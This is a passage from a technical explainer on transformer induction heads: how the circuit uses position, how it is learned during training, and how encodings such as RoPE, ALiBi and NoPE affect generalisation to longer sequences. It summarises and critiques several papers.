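3. In a later layer, the induction head uses the copied vector as its query, shifts it forward by one position, attends to the token at that address and copies it.

On the input "A B C A", the duplicate-token head at position 4 attends to the first A and copies $p_1$. The induction head then looks for $p_2$ and finds B. With sinusoidal vectors, the rotation $B$ that satisfies $p_{j-1} = B\,p_j$ is enough for the shift. A head with $M = B$ gives the key at position $j$ the score

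$$p_1^{\top} B\, p_j = p_1^{\top} p_{j-1}$$

which is largest at $j = 2$. This link between the heads is query composition, because the earlier head's output becomes part of the later head's query. The circuit needs no previous-token head.

Distance affects only the first step, which is an ordinary content match. Once the head has copied the earlier token's position, a token 900 positions back is as easy to find as one 9 positions back. The post *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* describes three duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small. Two of them, L0H1 and L0H10, give exponentially less attention to copies further back. The third, L0H5, attends almost equally to copies at any distance, so it is the natural candidate for pointing to distant tokens.

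The algorithm has a weakness that key composition does not share, because a duplicate-token head also matches the current token. If a token occurs at positions 200 and 500, L0H5 at position 500 gives about half of its attention to each, so its output mixes the addresses of both positions. The causal mask hides position 501, but position 500 has a vector similar to 501's and could still attract attention.

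Several earlier copies of a token produce a similar mixture of positions. The post found first-layer neurons whose response is roughly linear in the position that L0H5 copies. Such a neuron responds the same way to two copies at positions 100 and 300 as it does to a single copy at position 200. With the two copies, an induction head that read an equally coarse signal would attend to position 201, which holds no relevant token. In key composition, each earlier occurrence has its own key, so the positions can't blend.

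### Why RoPE and ALiBi do not directly support it

Neither RoPE nor ALiBi puts position into the values. A duplicate-token head in such a model can find the earlier occurrence, but it copies only the token's identity, which the current position already has.

The algorithm is still possible in principle. In the NoPE construction in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, the first block writes each token's absolute position into the residual stream, and a later duplicate-token head could copy that position. This requires an extra layer and a position signal precise enough to distinguish neighbouring tokens.

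Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) compare the two kinds of model in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. In GPT-2 small, they found five heads in layers 1 and 2 that write the current token's absolute position into new directions of the residual stream. Removing the 20 dimensions that hold this signal from the heads' outputs raised the loss by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0011 for 20 random dimensions. The removal affected the attention patterns of layer-2 heads most.

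Gemma-2-2B, which uses RoPE, has no such group of heads in its early layers. Its strongest induction head still has an induction score of 0.94, so a RoPE model can develop a strong induction head without this kind of position signal.

### Evidence that GPT-2 uses pointers

Olsson and colleagues say they saw evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2 and describe the steps, but they give no measurements. Later studies support parts of the account. L0H5 does copy position vectors, as the first two steps require, but the post on duplicate-token neurons did not examine whether induction heads read them. The five heads that Adler and colleagues studied show that later layers use absolute position, but their signal encodes the position of the current token, and a pointer has to encode the position of an earlier one.

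The evidence for key composition in the same model is stronger. It includes the name-task experiments and the edit to L4H11, and *Talking Heads* (2024) also treats the connection from L4H11 to induction head L5H5 as key composition. GPT-2 small has several induction heads, which could use different algorithms, or one head could combine them.

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compare pointer arithmetic with a model of how people recall word lists. They also found that L5H1, the head with the highest induction score in GPT-2 small, has higher scores within two positions of the current token's earlier occurrence than four or more positions away, and higher scores after that occurrence than before it.

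Both algorithms would produce this shape. An imprecise previous-token head spreads the match over neighbouring positions, and so does a pointer, because positions next to the target have similar vectors. Replacing the copied position vector would distinguish between the two algorithms. If the head uses a pointer, changing the stored address from 200 to 300 should move its attention from position 201 to position 301. Olsson and colleagues do not report such a test.

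### When the current token has occurred twice

Distance also matters when a token has two earlier occurrences with different successors, because the encoding can favour one of them. Suppose A was followed by B about 1,000 tokens ago and by C about 10 tokens ago. In a NoPE model, equally good matches get equal weight. The flattest ALiBi head gives C about 48 times as much weight as B. A RoPE head with an amplitude of 15 at a rate of 0.0001 gives C 1.08 times as much.

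A preference for later matches can also appear without any term for distance. The post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* tested a two-layer transformer without MLPs on short sequences of the form "A B … A C … A", with random tokens in the gaps. The last A stayed at position 12 while the second A moved from position 4 to 10, and results were averaged over 2,000 random samples for each arrangement. The model gave B and C about equal probability when the second A was at positions 4 to 7. From position 8 on, the probability of C rose considerably, while B's stayed about the same. The induction head, L1H6, also attended more to C when C was closer to the end.

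On random tokens with no repeats, the same head gave more attention to later tokens, in sequences of both 7 and 48 tokens. This trend persisted when the post removed the position vectors from the model. It persisted even with almost any seven of the eight first-layer heads switched off, so no particular head seems to cause it.

The post tentatively attributes the trend to averaging. Most first-layer heads spread their attention over all earlier tokens, so their outputs shrink with position, as Chi and colleagues found in NoPE models. This shrinkage explains why the keys change with position, but it favours later tokens only if the larger outputs near the start lower the attention score.

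Under this explanation, the head attends more to tokens far from the start of the sequence, not to tokens close to the query. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities because the last A never moved, so a later match was always closer.

Shrinkage also explains the jump at position 8 poorly, because the averages shrink fastest at the start of the sequence and the preference for C appeared only near the end. First-layer heads that attend to the last few tokens could explain the jump, since they can carry C directly to the final position when C is one to three tokens back.

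If averaging causes the general trend, it should have little effect in long texts. The average shrinks by 42% between positions 5 and 15 but by only 0.5% between positions 1,000 and 1,010, so two matches at those later positions would receive almost the same attention.

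## Learning the circuit during training

With enough layers, a transformer can implement an induction circuit under any encoding, but gradient descent has to find the weights from a random start. Bietti and colleagues followed this process one weight matrix at a time in a very small model, and Wang and Sato repeated the analysis with a relative encoding in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*. In both, the encoding matters mainly at the last step, when the previous-token head forms.

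### A task that requires copying

Bietti and colleagues generated text one character at a time from a vocabulary of 65 characters. Each character depends only on the one before it, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare's writing, so a model can memorise most of these statistics. The exceptions are a few trigger characters in each sequence, whose successors vary between sequences. If "t" is a trigger with the successor "k", the model cannot predict the first "k", but it can copy it from the second "t" onward. The researchers measured accuracy only on these later occurrences.

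An ordinary two-layer transformer solves this task, but its weights are hard to interpret. For the training study, the researchers therefore used a simpler model with one head per layer and no MLPs. The token embeddings, position vectors and value matrices keep their random initial values, and the query matrices are fixed at the identity. Three matrices remain trainable:

- The first layer's key matrix should pair each position with the one before it, which makes the head a previous-token head.
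- The second layer's key matrix should pair each token with its copied form, which makes the head an induction head.
- The second layer's output matrix should turn an attended token into a prediction of that token.

Fixed random embeddings let researchers check directly what each matrix has stored. A matrix's recall is the share of desired pairs for which it gives the correct partner the highest score. For example, the first layer's key matrix is correct for position 50 if it gives position 49 the highest score.

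### From the output back to the previous-token head

To find the order of learning, Bietti and colleagues froze some of the matrices for the first 300 training steps. The key matrices made no progress while the output matrix was frozen, but the output matrix learned the right pairs on its own while both heads still spread their attention evenly. The second layer's key matrix was easier to learn without the first layer's than the first layer's was without the second's, although training both together worked better than training either alone.

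A proof for an idealised case explains this order. It assumes one trigger that occurs exactly twice, the second time at the final position $T$, and it makes all tokens equally likely. Each matrix starts at zero and takes a single gradient step:

1. The output matrix learns from an average. Both layers attend evenly, so the final position receives a mixture of all tokens in the sequence. The correct answer is always in that mixture, because it followed the first trigger, while other tokens are there only by chance. The gradient therefore links each token to a prediction of itself. Accuracy stays near chance, since every token in the sequence gets the same boost.
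2. The second layer's key matrix learns from the first layer's even averages. From the first trigger onward, the trigger makes up a share $1/t$ of the average at position $t$. This share is higher at the token right after the trigger than at a typical position, and that token is the right one to attend to. The gradient links the trigger as a query to the copied trigger as a key.
3. The first layer's key matrix learns last. The second head now attends to every position from the first trigger onward, because all of their averages contain the trigger. The prediction improves if the copy at the token after the trigger contains more of the trigger, so the gradient pushes the first head at that position to attend one step back.

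The encoding has its main effect in step 3. Wang and Sato obtain the same result as Bietti and colleagues for the output matrix and use the same argument for the second layer's key matrix. The order can differ between settings. In their proof for RoPE, Cheng and colleagues train the first layer before the second, but they chose that order.

The training data also affect how fast the circuit forms. When Bietti and colleagues trained the model on all tokens and added a layer that could store the Shakespeare statistics, the model learned those statistics sooner than it learned to copy. It took longer to learn to copy when there were fewer triggers, when the fixed triggers were rare characters, and when the triggers changed from sequence to sequence. A comparison of encodings would therefore require training every model on the same data.

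### Why late positions learn slowly

Let $M$ be the product of the first layer's query and key matrices, which here is just the trainable key matrix, and let $t_q$ be the position of the first trigger. After the third gradient step, the score from position $t$ to the position before it is

$$p_t^{\top} M\, p_{t-1} \approx \frac{c}{t}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{t}\Big)\, P(t_q = t-1)$$

The constant $c$ combines the learning rate with the strengths of the links from the first two steps and is the same at every position. Every permitted position except lag 1 gets a small negative score, $-\frac{c}{t^2}P(t_q = t-1)$, so lag 1 scores higher than each of them by $c\,P(t_q = t-1)/t$.

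The factor $1/t$ comes from the softmax. If a token has attention weight $a$, a small increase in its score raises the weight by $a(1-a)$ times that increase. Before training, position $t$ gives each of the $t$ tokens it can attend to a weight of $1/t$, so the gradient for the preceding token's score contains the factor $\frac{1}{t}(1-\frac{1}{t})$. The probability appears because only sequences whose first trigger is at $t-1$ provide a useful signal for learning the link from position $t$ to $t-1$.

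Suppose that the first trigger is equally likely to be at position 19 or position 199, and that a gradient step is just large enough to put 90% of the attention from position 20 on lag 1.

| | Position 20 | Position 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to lag 1 before the step | 5% | 0.5% |
| Lead of lag 1 after the step | 5.1 | 0.51 |
| Attention to lag 1 after the step | 90% | 0.8% |

At position 200, lag 1's lead in attention score is a tenth of its size at position 20, and lag 1 competes with ten times as many tokens. Giving it 90% of the attention therefore takes a step almost 15 times as large. Further training reduces this difference only slowly, because the gradient stays small while the attention weight on lag 1 is small. A rough calculation with the other matrices held fixed suggests that position 200 needs more than eight times as long as position 20 to put half of its attention on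 lag 1.

The placement of triggers makes the difference larger. In the proof, the second trigger is fixed at the final position, so the first is about equally likely to be at any earlier position. In the experiments, the loss covers every later occurrence, and most triggers first appear early. If a trigger fills one position in 65 at random, its first occurrence is about 16 times as likely at position 19 as at position 199. Together with the factor of ten, this makes the link at position 20 roughly 160 times as strong as the link at position 200. Late triggers also leave fewer repeats to learn from, an effect not included in this estimate.

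The simplified model's recall rose much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones, as the formula predicts. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to triggers first appearing early, which leaves little need for the previous-token head at late positions. The factor $1/t$ could also explain the pattern, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

The formula is less reliable for the experiment's settings than this agreement suggests. It drops terms of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the vocabulary size, which assumes a large vocabulary. With 65 characters and sequences of 256, the dropped terms could exceed the probability that the first trigger falls at any particular position, which is about 1/255 if all positions are equally likely. The model still learned the circuit, so the bounds are probably looser than necessary.

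### One link that serves all positions

Wang and Sato replaced the position vectors with a simplified relative encoding. Each lag has a fixed random vector $r_{\text{lag}}$, which the model adds to the key of the token at that lag. Queries and values contain only the token embedding, so the first layer's score is proportional to

$$e(t_i)^{\top} M\,\big(e(t_j) + r_{i-j}\big)$$

For a previous-token head, $M$ has to link each query token to the vector $r_1$. The link from "k" to $r_1$ works equally well at positions 20 and 200 because the vector for lag 1 is the same at both.

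Under the same three gradient steps as before, the strength of this link is proportional to

$$\sum_{t} \frac{P(t_q = t-1)}{t}$$

The factor $1/t$ remains, but the sum runs over all positions. A trigger at position 5 therefore strengthens a link that the head later uses at position 200. With absolute position vectors, it strengthens only the link from position 6 to position 5.

The link is shared across positions but not across tokens. Each sequence mainly strengthens the link of the token that follows the trigger, and any particular token follows the trigger in only $1/N$ of sequences. Wang and Sato's proof includes this factor in its intermediate equations, but their theorem omits it. The factor changes the comparison with the absolute encoding. Suppose the vocabulary has $N = 65$ tokens and the first trigger is equally likely at each of the first 255 positions. In units where the absolute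 link is $\frac{1}{t}(1-\frac{1}{t})$, the relative link is about 0.069.

| Position | Absolute link | Relative link |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.069 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.069 |

The relative encoding's links are stronger than the absolute encoding's from position 14 onward, and about 14 times stronger at position 200. By the same calculation, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each relative link would be weaker than the absolute link even at position 200. The advantage of a relative encoding in this design therefore depends on a small vocabulary. Real models can avoid the problem if their queries share a component, because a single link from that component to lag 1 then works for every token. The previous-token heads that Cheng and colleagues studied in RoPE models come close to this because their queries or keys are nearly constant.

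### Attention to the previous token at late positions

Wang and Sato tested the prediction on the trigger task, again using Shakespeare's character statistics, with five random triggers per sequence. They trained two-layer models with 256-dimensional embeddings for 1,000 steps and computed the loss only on the successors of triggers. In one experiment, they trained on sequences of 256 characters. The relative model stored more than 90% of the desired links in its first layer. The absolute model learned few of the links beyond position 128, so its first head failed to attend to the previous token in the second half of sequences, even at the length used in training.

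The result fits the formula, but it was measured after 1,000 steps, so it does not show whether the absolute model would eventually learn the late positions. The model might stop improving instead, because once it has learned to copy from early triggers, it has little left to gain from learning the late positions.

In a second experiment, both models were trained on sequences of 128 characters and tested on sequences of 256. Accuracy was measured on the characters that come right after a trigger, starting from the trigger's second occurrence.

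| Model | Accuracy, first 128 positions | Accuracy, all 256 positions | Attention to previous token, first 128 | Attention to previous token, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 82.8% | 79.3% | 0.546 | 0.198 |
| Relative | 87.3% | 89.7% | 0.951 | 0.934 |

The absolute model's attention to the previous token fell by almost two thirds, while the relative model's barely changed. The absolute model was not trained on positions beyond 128, so its first layer has not learned to link each of those positions to the one before it. Its attention maps already lose the previous-token pattern after about position 100, within the training range, as expected given that late positions are learned slowly.

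The exact size of the fall is uncertain. If the figures were plain averages over positions, a value of 0.546 in the first half would make the average over all 256 at least 0.273, but the reported average is 0.198. That average must give more weight to later positions or use a different set of tokens. Wang and Sato also call the same column an attention score in one place and memory recall in another.

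Accuracy fell much less than attention, from 82.8% to 79.3%. The 79.3% includes the first half, so accuracy in the second half alone was lower, probably between 76% and 79%. An induction head can correctly predict a successor at a late position if the trigger occurred even once at an early position, where the previous-token head works.

Wang and Sato call a sequence without early triggers contrived. That is true of a sequence with none of the five triggers in its first 128 positions, but a single trigger that first appears later is enough to cause an error. If each position has a 1 in 65 chance of holding a given character, that character is absent from the first 128 positions in about 14% of sequences.

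### How far the results carry over

Both proofs apply to a two-layer model without MLPs in which each matrix takes a single gradient step, in a fixed order. In a standard transformer, the matrices and embeddings train together over many steps.

The assumption of fixed random position vectors is especially strong for the absolute encoding. With sinusoidal vectors or GPT-2's helix, neighbouring positions share structure, so a gradient at position 100 also changes the scores at position 101. The $1/t$ penalty therefore applies to an absolute encoding without this shared structure, and it probably overstates the problem for GPT-2.

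Random vectors for each lag also differ from RoPE and ALiBi. Under RoPE, all lags share the same rotations, so a change that favours lag 1 also affects other lags. Under ALiBi, a first-layer head mainly has to learn to suppress the current token.

The relative model's first layer links lag 1 to each token separately, so the head does not attend to the preceding token when the current token did not appear in training. Wang and Sato note that only the absolute model can find the previous token in that case. This limitation is due to the simplified design, in which queries have no shared component.

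The relative model's first head sometimes attends to the current token instead of the preceding one. In the proof, the gradient also creates some association with lag 0, which explains this behavior.

The three-step argument also suggests what other encodings would change. These are predictions, and neither paper tests them:

- **ALiBi.** Before training, the steepest head in an eight-head ALiBi layer already gives lag 1 about 24% of its attention at any late position, compared with 0.5% for an even head at position 200. The token after a trigger therefore contains much more of that trigger from the start, which should give the second layer's key matrix a stronger signal in step 2. The ceiling on attention to lag 1 would then limit how far the first layer can improve.
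- **RoPE.** Random initial weights give nearly even attention, so the factor $1/t$ applies at first. All positions train the same rotated queries and keys, so their gradients add up as in the relative model.
- **NoPE.** Step 3 has nothing to work with in the first layer, so the previous-token head would have to form in a later one.

### Faster learning with RoPE on a distance task

A different experiment compares real encodings during training, though not on an induction task. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers to classify the distance between two marked words in a random sequence into one of several ranges. The vocabulary had 1,000 words. They tested absolute position vectors, T5's bias, ALiBi, RoPE, NoPE and random embeddings, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

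RoPE learned fastest and reached the highest test accuracy, 92.6%. Absolute vectors came second. ALiBi did poorly, and T5's bias and NoPE failed, with NoPE reaching only 3.5%. With the random embeddings, the model memorised the training examples but did not generalise to new ones.

The task depends on both content and position, and Gu and colleagues attribute RoPE's advantage to the way it combines them. ALiBi and T5 add a term to the attention score that depends only on the distance between two words. RoPE multiplies the match between two words by a function of their distance, so distance can affect the score of the marked pair while other pairs stay near zero.

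On a second task, where the model counted marked words and position was irrelevant, RoPE reached 69.4% and NoPE 77.7%. Whether RoPE gives a fast start therefore depends on the task. DeepSeek's attention design, which gives each head one part with rotation and one without, reached 88.3% on the distance task and 97.4% on the counting task.

The researchers removed the RoPE model's heads one at a time to find out where it computes distance. Removing one particular head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other had almost no effect. They call this the single-head deposit pattern. It did not appear in the RoPE model trained to count. It was also absent from the NoPE model on the distance task, but that model's accuracy was only 3.5% to begin with, so removing a head could not have lowered it much.

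Adding absolute position vectors to the RoPE model spread the work more evenly in the first layer, but it was concentrated again in deeper layers. From the third layer on, removing the added vectors hurt no more than removing random vectors of the same length. In a model with only absolute vectors, removing them hurt more in every layer. RoPE therefore seems to discourage a model from keeping position in its residual stream, even when position is available there. This would also make pointer arithmetic less likely in RoPE models, since that algorithm requires copying positions.

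Gu and colleagues attribute the concentration to gradients. For a pair of marked words at distance $d$, training rewards the score at that distance and penalises others. Their analysis finds that the rewards can accumulate under RoPE, if the learning signal is strong enough, whereas under ALiBi they can cancel. A small lead of one head over the next then grows as the gradient passes down through the layers:

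$$\text{Margin}_l \ge \text{Margin}_L \prod_{k=l}^{L-1} \gamma_k, \qquad \gamma_k > 1$$

Here $L$ is the top layer, $l$ is a lower one, and $\gamma_k$ is the gain per layer. With a gain of 1.5 in every layer, a lead in the sixth layer would be 7.6 times as large in the first.

The ALiBi half of the argument is weak because it proves only that some batch of examples has gradients that cancel, not that this happens in ordinary training. A simpler explanation for the concentration is that one positional head may be enough, since accuracy on the distance task stayed nearly the same when only one or two heads had RoPE.

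The evidence that previous-token attention concentrates in a single head is mixed. Gemma-7B resembles this pattern, with one clear previous-token head in its first layer, but Cheng and colleagues found dozens of heads in each RoPE model that give lag 1 some of their attention. Large language models with RoPE therefore spread attention to lag 1 across many heads, though the strongest heads may still account for most of it.

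### When induction heads appear

None of these three papers reports when induction heads appear in models that differ only in positional encoding. Wang and Sato come closest, but they compare random position vectors with random lag vectors, and they measure the first layer's links rather than when induction begins. Gu and colleagues compare the learning speed of real encodings, but their task does not involve copying the token after an earlier match. Two findings from other work are relevant but do not settle the question.

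Two-layer models developed in-context learning earlier when Olsson and colleagues supplied the previous token's key directly. An encoding that makes the previous token easier to find should therefore also make the circuit form earlier. However, the experiment only gives an upper bound on this effect and doesn't compare encodings such as RoPE and learned vectors.

Mistry and colleagues measured their five GPT-2 models only after training. The models had almost equal perplexities but widely different induction scores, so loss curves cannot replace a direct measurement. During training, two encodings could likewise reach the same loss at the same step with very different induction heads. Running the repeated-sequence test at regular checkpoints would show the difference. Ideally, the test would cover several random seeds for each encoding, because when induction heads form could also vary between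 runs of the same model.

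## Sequences longer than those seen in training

An induction circuit that works at every length in the training data can still fail on longer inputs. The ability to keep working on them is called length generalisation. Four things can go wrong, and each positional encoding is vulnerable to a different combination of them.

### Four ways the circuit can fail

The simplest failure occurs when a position has no trained vector. A model with a learned absolute encoding and a table of 1,024 positions has no vector to add to token 1,025. If the table has rows for positions beyond the training length, training never changes them usefully. Wang and Sato's absolute model had this problem at twice its training length.

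The rule for finding lag 1 can also fail when every position has a representation. In a NoPE model that counts from the start token, the first MLP has to turn the fraction $1/i$ into a position. Training on 1,024 tokens covers fractions down to about 0.001, but position 2,048 produces about 0.0005, which is outside that range. Sinusoidal vectors exist for every position, and one rotation matrix would work for finding lag 1 at all of them, but training constrains the head's matrix only on the vectors that occurred.

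The induction head is instead vulnerable to matches further back than any in training. In RoPE, a pair of dimensions that rotates 0.001 radians per token turns about 2 radians over 2,048 tokens and 4 radians over 4,096, and the head never had to match tokens at the larger angles during training. In ALiBi, the penalty at slope 1/256 grows from 8 to 16 over the same distances, and heads with steeper slopes can fail to attend to the match at all when its attention weight rounds to zero.

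Finally, a longer input spreads attention over more tokens. This effect, called dilution, weakens both heads in the circuit even if neither makes an error in position or content.

| Encoding | Untrained positions | Lag-1 rule changes at new positions | Match at an unseen distance | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | yes | yes | only through leftover position terms | yes |
| Sinusoidal | no, but the vectors are new | possibly | only through leftover position terms | yes |
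| RoPE | no | no, in the first layer | yes | yes |
| ALiBi | no | no | yes, the penalty keeps growing | very little |
| NoPE | no | yes, the position signal fades | no | yes |

ALiBi mostly avoids dilution because its penalty also applies to distant competitors.

### The 2023 comparison of five schemes

In the best-known experiment on this question, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) compared sinusoidal encoding, T5's learned bias, ALiBi, RoPE and NoPE on ten tasks, including copying, reversing, addition and sorting. They left out learned absolute vectors because they cannot represent unseen positions. Each model had 12 layers and about 107 million parameters and learned one task from scratch, with three random seeds for each combination of encoding and task. For most tasks, training examples had up to 20 items and test examples up to 40.

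Nearly all models were almost perfect at the trained lengths. On longer inputs, NoPE had the best average rank, followed closely by T5's bias. ALiBi came in the middle, and RoPE and sinusoidal encoding did poorly.

An induction circuit would help with only some variants of the copying task. In one, the input was a single token repeated many times, so the model had to count. In another, the model had to write a replacement token for each input token. Only the variant with random words resembles the repeated-sequence test. There, once the model has written the first word, an induction head can find that word in the input and copy the next one. If the word appears more than once in the input, there are several possible matches.

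The reason NoPE did best is less certain than the ranking. Kazemnejad and colleagues examined attention in models that wrote out intermediate steps on the addition task. Models with NoPE or T5's bias attended to both nearby and distant tokens, those with ALiBi favoured nearby tokens, and those with RoPE or sinusoidal encoding spread their attention more evenly. This evidence is correlational, because they did not change the attention patterns to test whether accuracy also changed.

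The test lengths offer another explanation. Doubling an input from 20 to 40 items adds only a few dozen tokens, so NoPE's two weaknesses, dilution and a fading position signal, have little effect. RoPE and sinusoidal encoding produce unfamiliar angles or vectors as soon as the sequence exceeds the training length. Copying makes this worse if the model copies by position, because the source word is about one input length back, and that distance doubles when the input does.

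Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, mostly code, with a context of 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity on the last tokens of each document, at most 200, while giving the model more and more of the preceding text. These are the results for documents of 4,000 to 4,250 tokens:

| Context length | NoPE | ALiBi | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
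| 1,024 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,200 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 1,400 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 159 |
| 1,600 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 723 |
| 1,800 | 27 | 14 | 1,115 |
| 2,048 | 110 | 38 | 989 |

The paper describes NoPE and ALiBi as generalising up to 1,800 tokens, but at that length perplexity is more than nine times its 1,024-token value for NoPE and almost five times for ALiBi. A limit of about 1,600 fits the figures better. RoPE breaks down much earlier. Its lag-1 rule does not change with position, so attention to distant tokens is the more likely cause. Many heads attend to the first token when no other token is relevant, and in a longer context that token is at a lag that never occurred in training. The sharp rise in ALiBi's perplexity is harder to explain, because neither its lag-1 rule nor its dilution should change much between 1,400 and 2,048 tokens.

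The ranking from the small models also did not hold for pretrained models. When the researchers fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same tasks, the encodings performed identically, because the examples were far shorter than the 1,024-token context. The 2023 ranking therefore applies to models trained from scratch on short sequences. Later work has divided the problem into smaller parts, beginning with the lag-1 rule.

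### Testing the lag-1 rule alone

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a single attention head to output the token a fixed number of places before the last one. The tokens are random, so their content doesn't help predict the target. At lag 1, the head's task is the same as a previous-token head's, but only at the final position. The head has 64 dimensions, the vocabulary has 20 tokens, and the training sequences are 8 to 16 tokens long.

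With the target at lag 1, RoPE's accuracy fell from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48, averaged over eight seeds. The learned absolute encoding's accuracy was perfect up to length 16 and then dropped to about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for guessing.

Singh and colleagues attribute RoPE's success to absolute positions canceling out. The lag with the highest average score at length 16 therefore also has the highest score at length 48, unless a lag available only in the longer sequence scores higher. In their trained RoPE heads, the peak stayed on the target lag for every seed and length.

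A head that uses RoPE can still fail on sequences longer than those seen in training. With the softmax removed and the raw scores used as weights, accuracy with the target at lag 2 was 0.96 at the trained lengths but 0.07 at length 48. Training had fixed the score only at the few lags it covered, so the score at other lags could be just as large. With the softmax, training produced a sum of cosines that peaked at the target lag and stayed lower elsewhere. RoPE therefore makes a learned rule carry over to longer sequences, but the cancellation of absolute positions does not by itself make the rule work at new lags.

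The absolute head fails because it becomes tied to the training range, which the paper calls position pinning. With a target at lag 2 and training sequences of up to 16 tokens, the target in the longest training sequence is at position 13, counting from 0. On longer sequences, heads trained with strong weight decay (a penalty that shrinks unused weights) attended to about position 13 regardless of length. Without weight decay, the position they attended to varied between seeds and averaged about 7. In both cases, this position stayed inside the trained range while the target moved later as the sequences got longer.

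Singh and colleagues also tried to repair the trained model by interpolating its position table, reusing the last trained vector, or rescaling the positions, but accuracy stayed at chance. Rescaling fails because squeezing 48 positions into a table of 16 puts neighbouring tokens a third of a trained step apart, so a head that learned to attend two tokens back attends six tokens back. The paper does not test a table with a helix like GPT-2's, where one could continue the curve past its end.

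The other relative schemes behaved as expected from their formulas. ALiBi's accuracy stayed at about 0.97 at every length when the target was at lag 1, but was only 0.11 to 0.13 when the target was at lag 2, which a single decaying bias cannot isolate. ALiBi can reach 0.97 despite its ceiling on lag-1 attention because the answer is right as long as the preceding token outweighs the others. T5's bias could select any lag, but its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 as sequences grew longer.

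### How fast attention erodes

Dilution accounts for RoPE's gradual decline. Singh and colleagues fitted the attention weight on the target at sequence length $L$ with

$$a(L) \approx \frac{1}{\alpha + c\,(L-1)}$$

where $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants estimated from the trained heads. At lag 1 they found $\alpha = 0.82$ and $c = 0.022$, which gives the preceding token 87% of the attention at length 16 and 54% at length 48. At lag 2, $c$ was 0.0067, and the weight at length 48 was still about 70%.

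Attention at lag 1 erodes faster because the heads locate the target differently. With the target at lag 2 or 3, the average query and key were rotated relative to each other so that the cosine sum peaked at the target. With the target at lag 1, the positional part of the score peaked at the current token, and the head relied on content to suppress that token. The head worked more like a previous-token head in an ALiBi model than like one using the one-step rotation that RoPE makes possible.

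The rate also depends on head size, because more coordinate pairs can form a sharper peak. For a target at lag 2, the constant $c$ was 0.017 with 32 dimensions, 0.007 with 64 and 0.0004 with 128. Splitting 64 dimensions among four heads reduced the average peak weight at length 48 from 0.69 to 0.30. The heads in released RoPE models are larger and much sharper, and several keep most of their attention on lag 1 over 6,000 random tokens.

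In an induction circuit, dilution weakens both the previous-token head's copy and the induction head's attention to the match. The induction head's keys contain the preceding token only to the extent that the previous-token head copied it. Suppose that a match scores 8 at length 16, where the copy has a weight of 87%, and that every other token scores 0. At length 48 the copy has a weight of 54%, so the match scores only about 5, and the induction head's attention to it falls from 99.5% to about 75%. If the match still scored 8, its attention would be 98%. In this example, the weaker copy reduces attention much more than the extra tokens do.

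Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison in a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer and MLPs. At every position, the model had to output the token three places back. With RoPE, accuracy stayed at 1.00 up to length 48. With the learned absolute encoding, it fell to 0.66, 0.51 and 0.37 at lengths 24, 32 and 48. These figures are close to the share of positions inside the trained range of 16 (0.67, 0.50 and 0.33), plus a few correct guesses. The lag in this task is still fixed, and they list a true two-layer induction circuit, in which a content match decides where to attend, as future work.

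### Random positions during training

If unfamiliar position numbers are the problem, a model can avoid them by training on the whole range it will use. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) assign each training sequence random position numbers between 0 and 1,000, sorted in ascending order. After training, the model spaces its tokens evenly over the same range, so tokens in a longer input are closer together. The method works with any encoding that takes position numbers as input.

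The experiments follow the setup of Kazemnejad and colleagues. Models are trained to copy up to 20 words and tested on up to 40. Only fully correct outputs count toward accuracy.

| Encoding | Ordinary positions | Random positions in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | almost no correct copies at unseen lengths | about 80% at twice the trained length |
| RoPE | almost no correct copies at unseen lengths | 83.7% on average at unseen lengths |
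| ALiBi | worse than with random positions | a smaller gain than for the other two |
| NoPE | about 20% at 1.5 times the trained length | not applicable |

NoPE's accuracy may therefore have been low even though it ranked best in 2023. On the variant that repeats a single token, random positions helped sinusoidal encoding and RoPE most, while ALiBi with random positions still did worse than NoPE. The RoPE models in this study rotate only 16 of each head's 64 dimensions and leave the other 48 without positional encoding, so the results may differ for models that rotate all dimensions.

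Shimizu and colleagues argue that ordinary sinusoidal vectors fail at new lengths because longer sequences add position vectors that extend into directions the model uses for content. Position vectors from a short sequence occupy only some directions in the residual stream, and the model can use the rest purely for content. With a longer sequence, position information would enter the subspace where an induction head matches tokens, even if the head had learned to ignore position. Keeping all position numbers within one fixed range prevents this.

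Random positions should also make the usual rotary previous-token head impossible. With 50 tokens spread over a range of 1,000, neighbours are on average 20 units apart, and the gap varies from pair to pair, so a fixed rotation between query and key cannot match the preceding token every time. The model has to find the nearest earlier token another way, for example by favouring high position numbers and suppressing the current token. Shimizu and colleagues measured accuracy, not attention, so their results do not show how the models do this.

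One published error suggests that two RoPE models combine content matching with some record of their place in the input, although a single example cannot establish this. The input contained the letter J three times, followed first by a dollar sign, then by B, then by F. When copying the second J, a RoPE model trained with random positions wrote F after it instead of B, and so did an ordinary RoPE model. An induction head makes this mistake when it matches a single token and picks the wrong occurrence. But after the wrong F, both models continued with the third J, as the original sequence requires. A head that matched only the F would have copied the word after F in the input.

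### Rescaling or removing RoPE after pretraining

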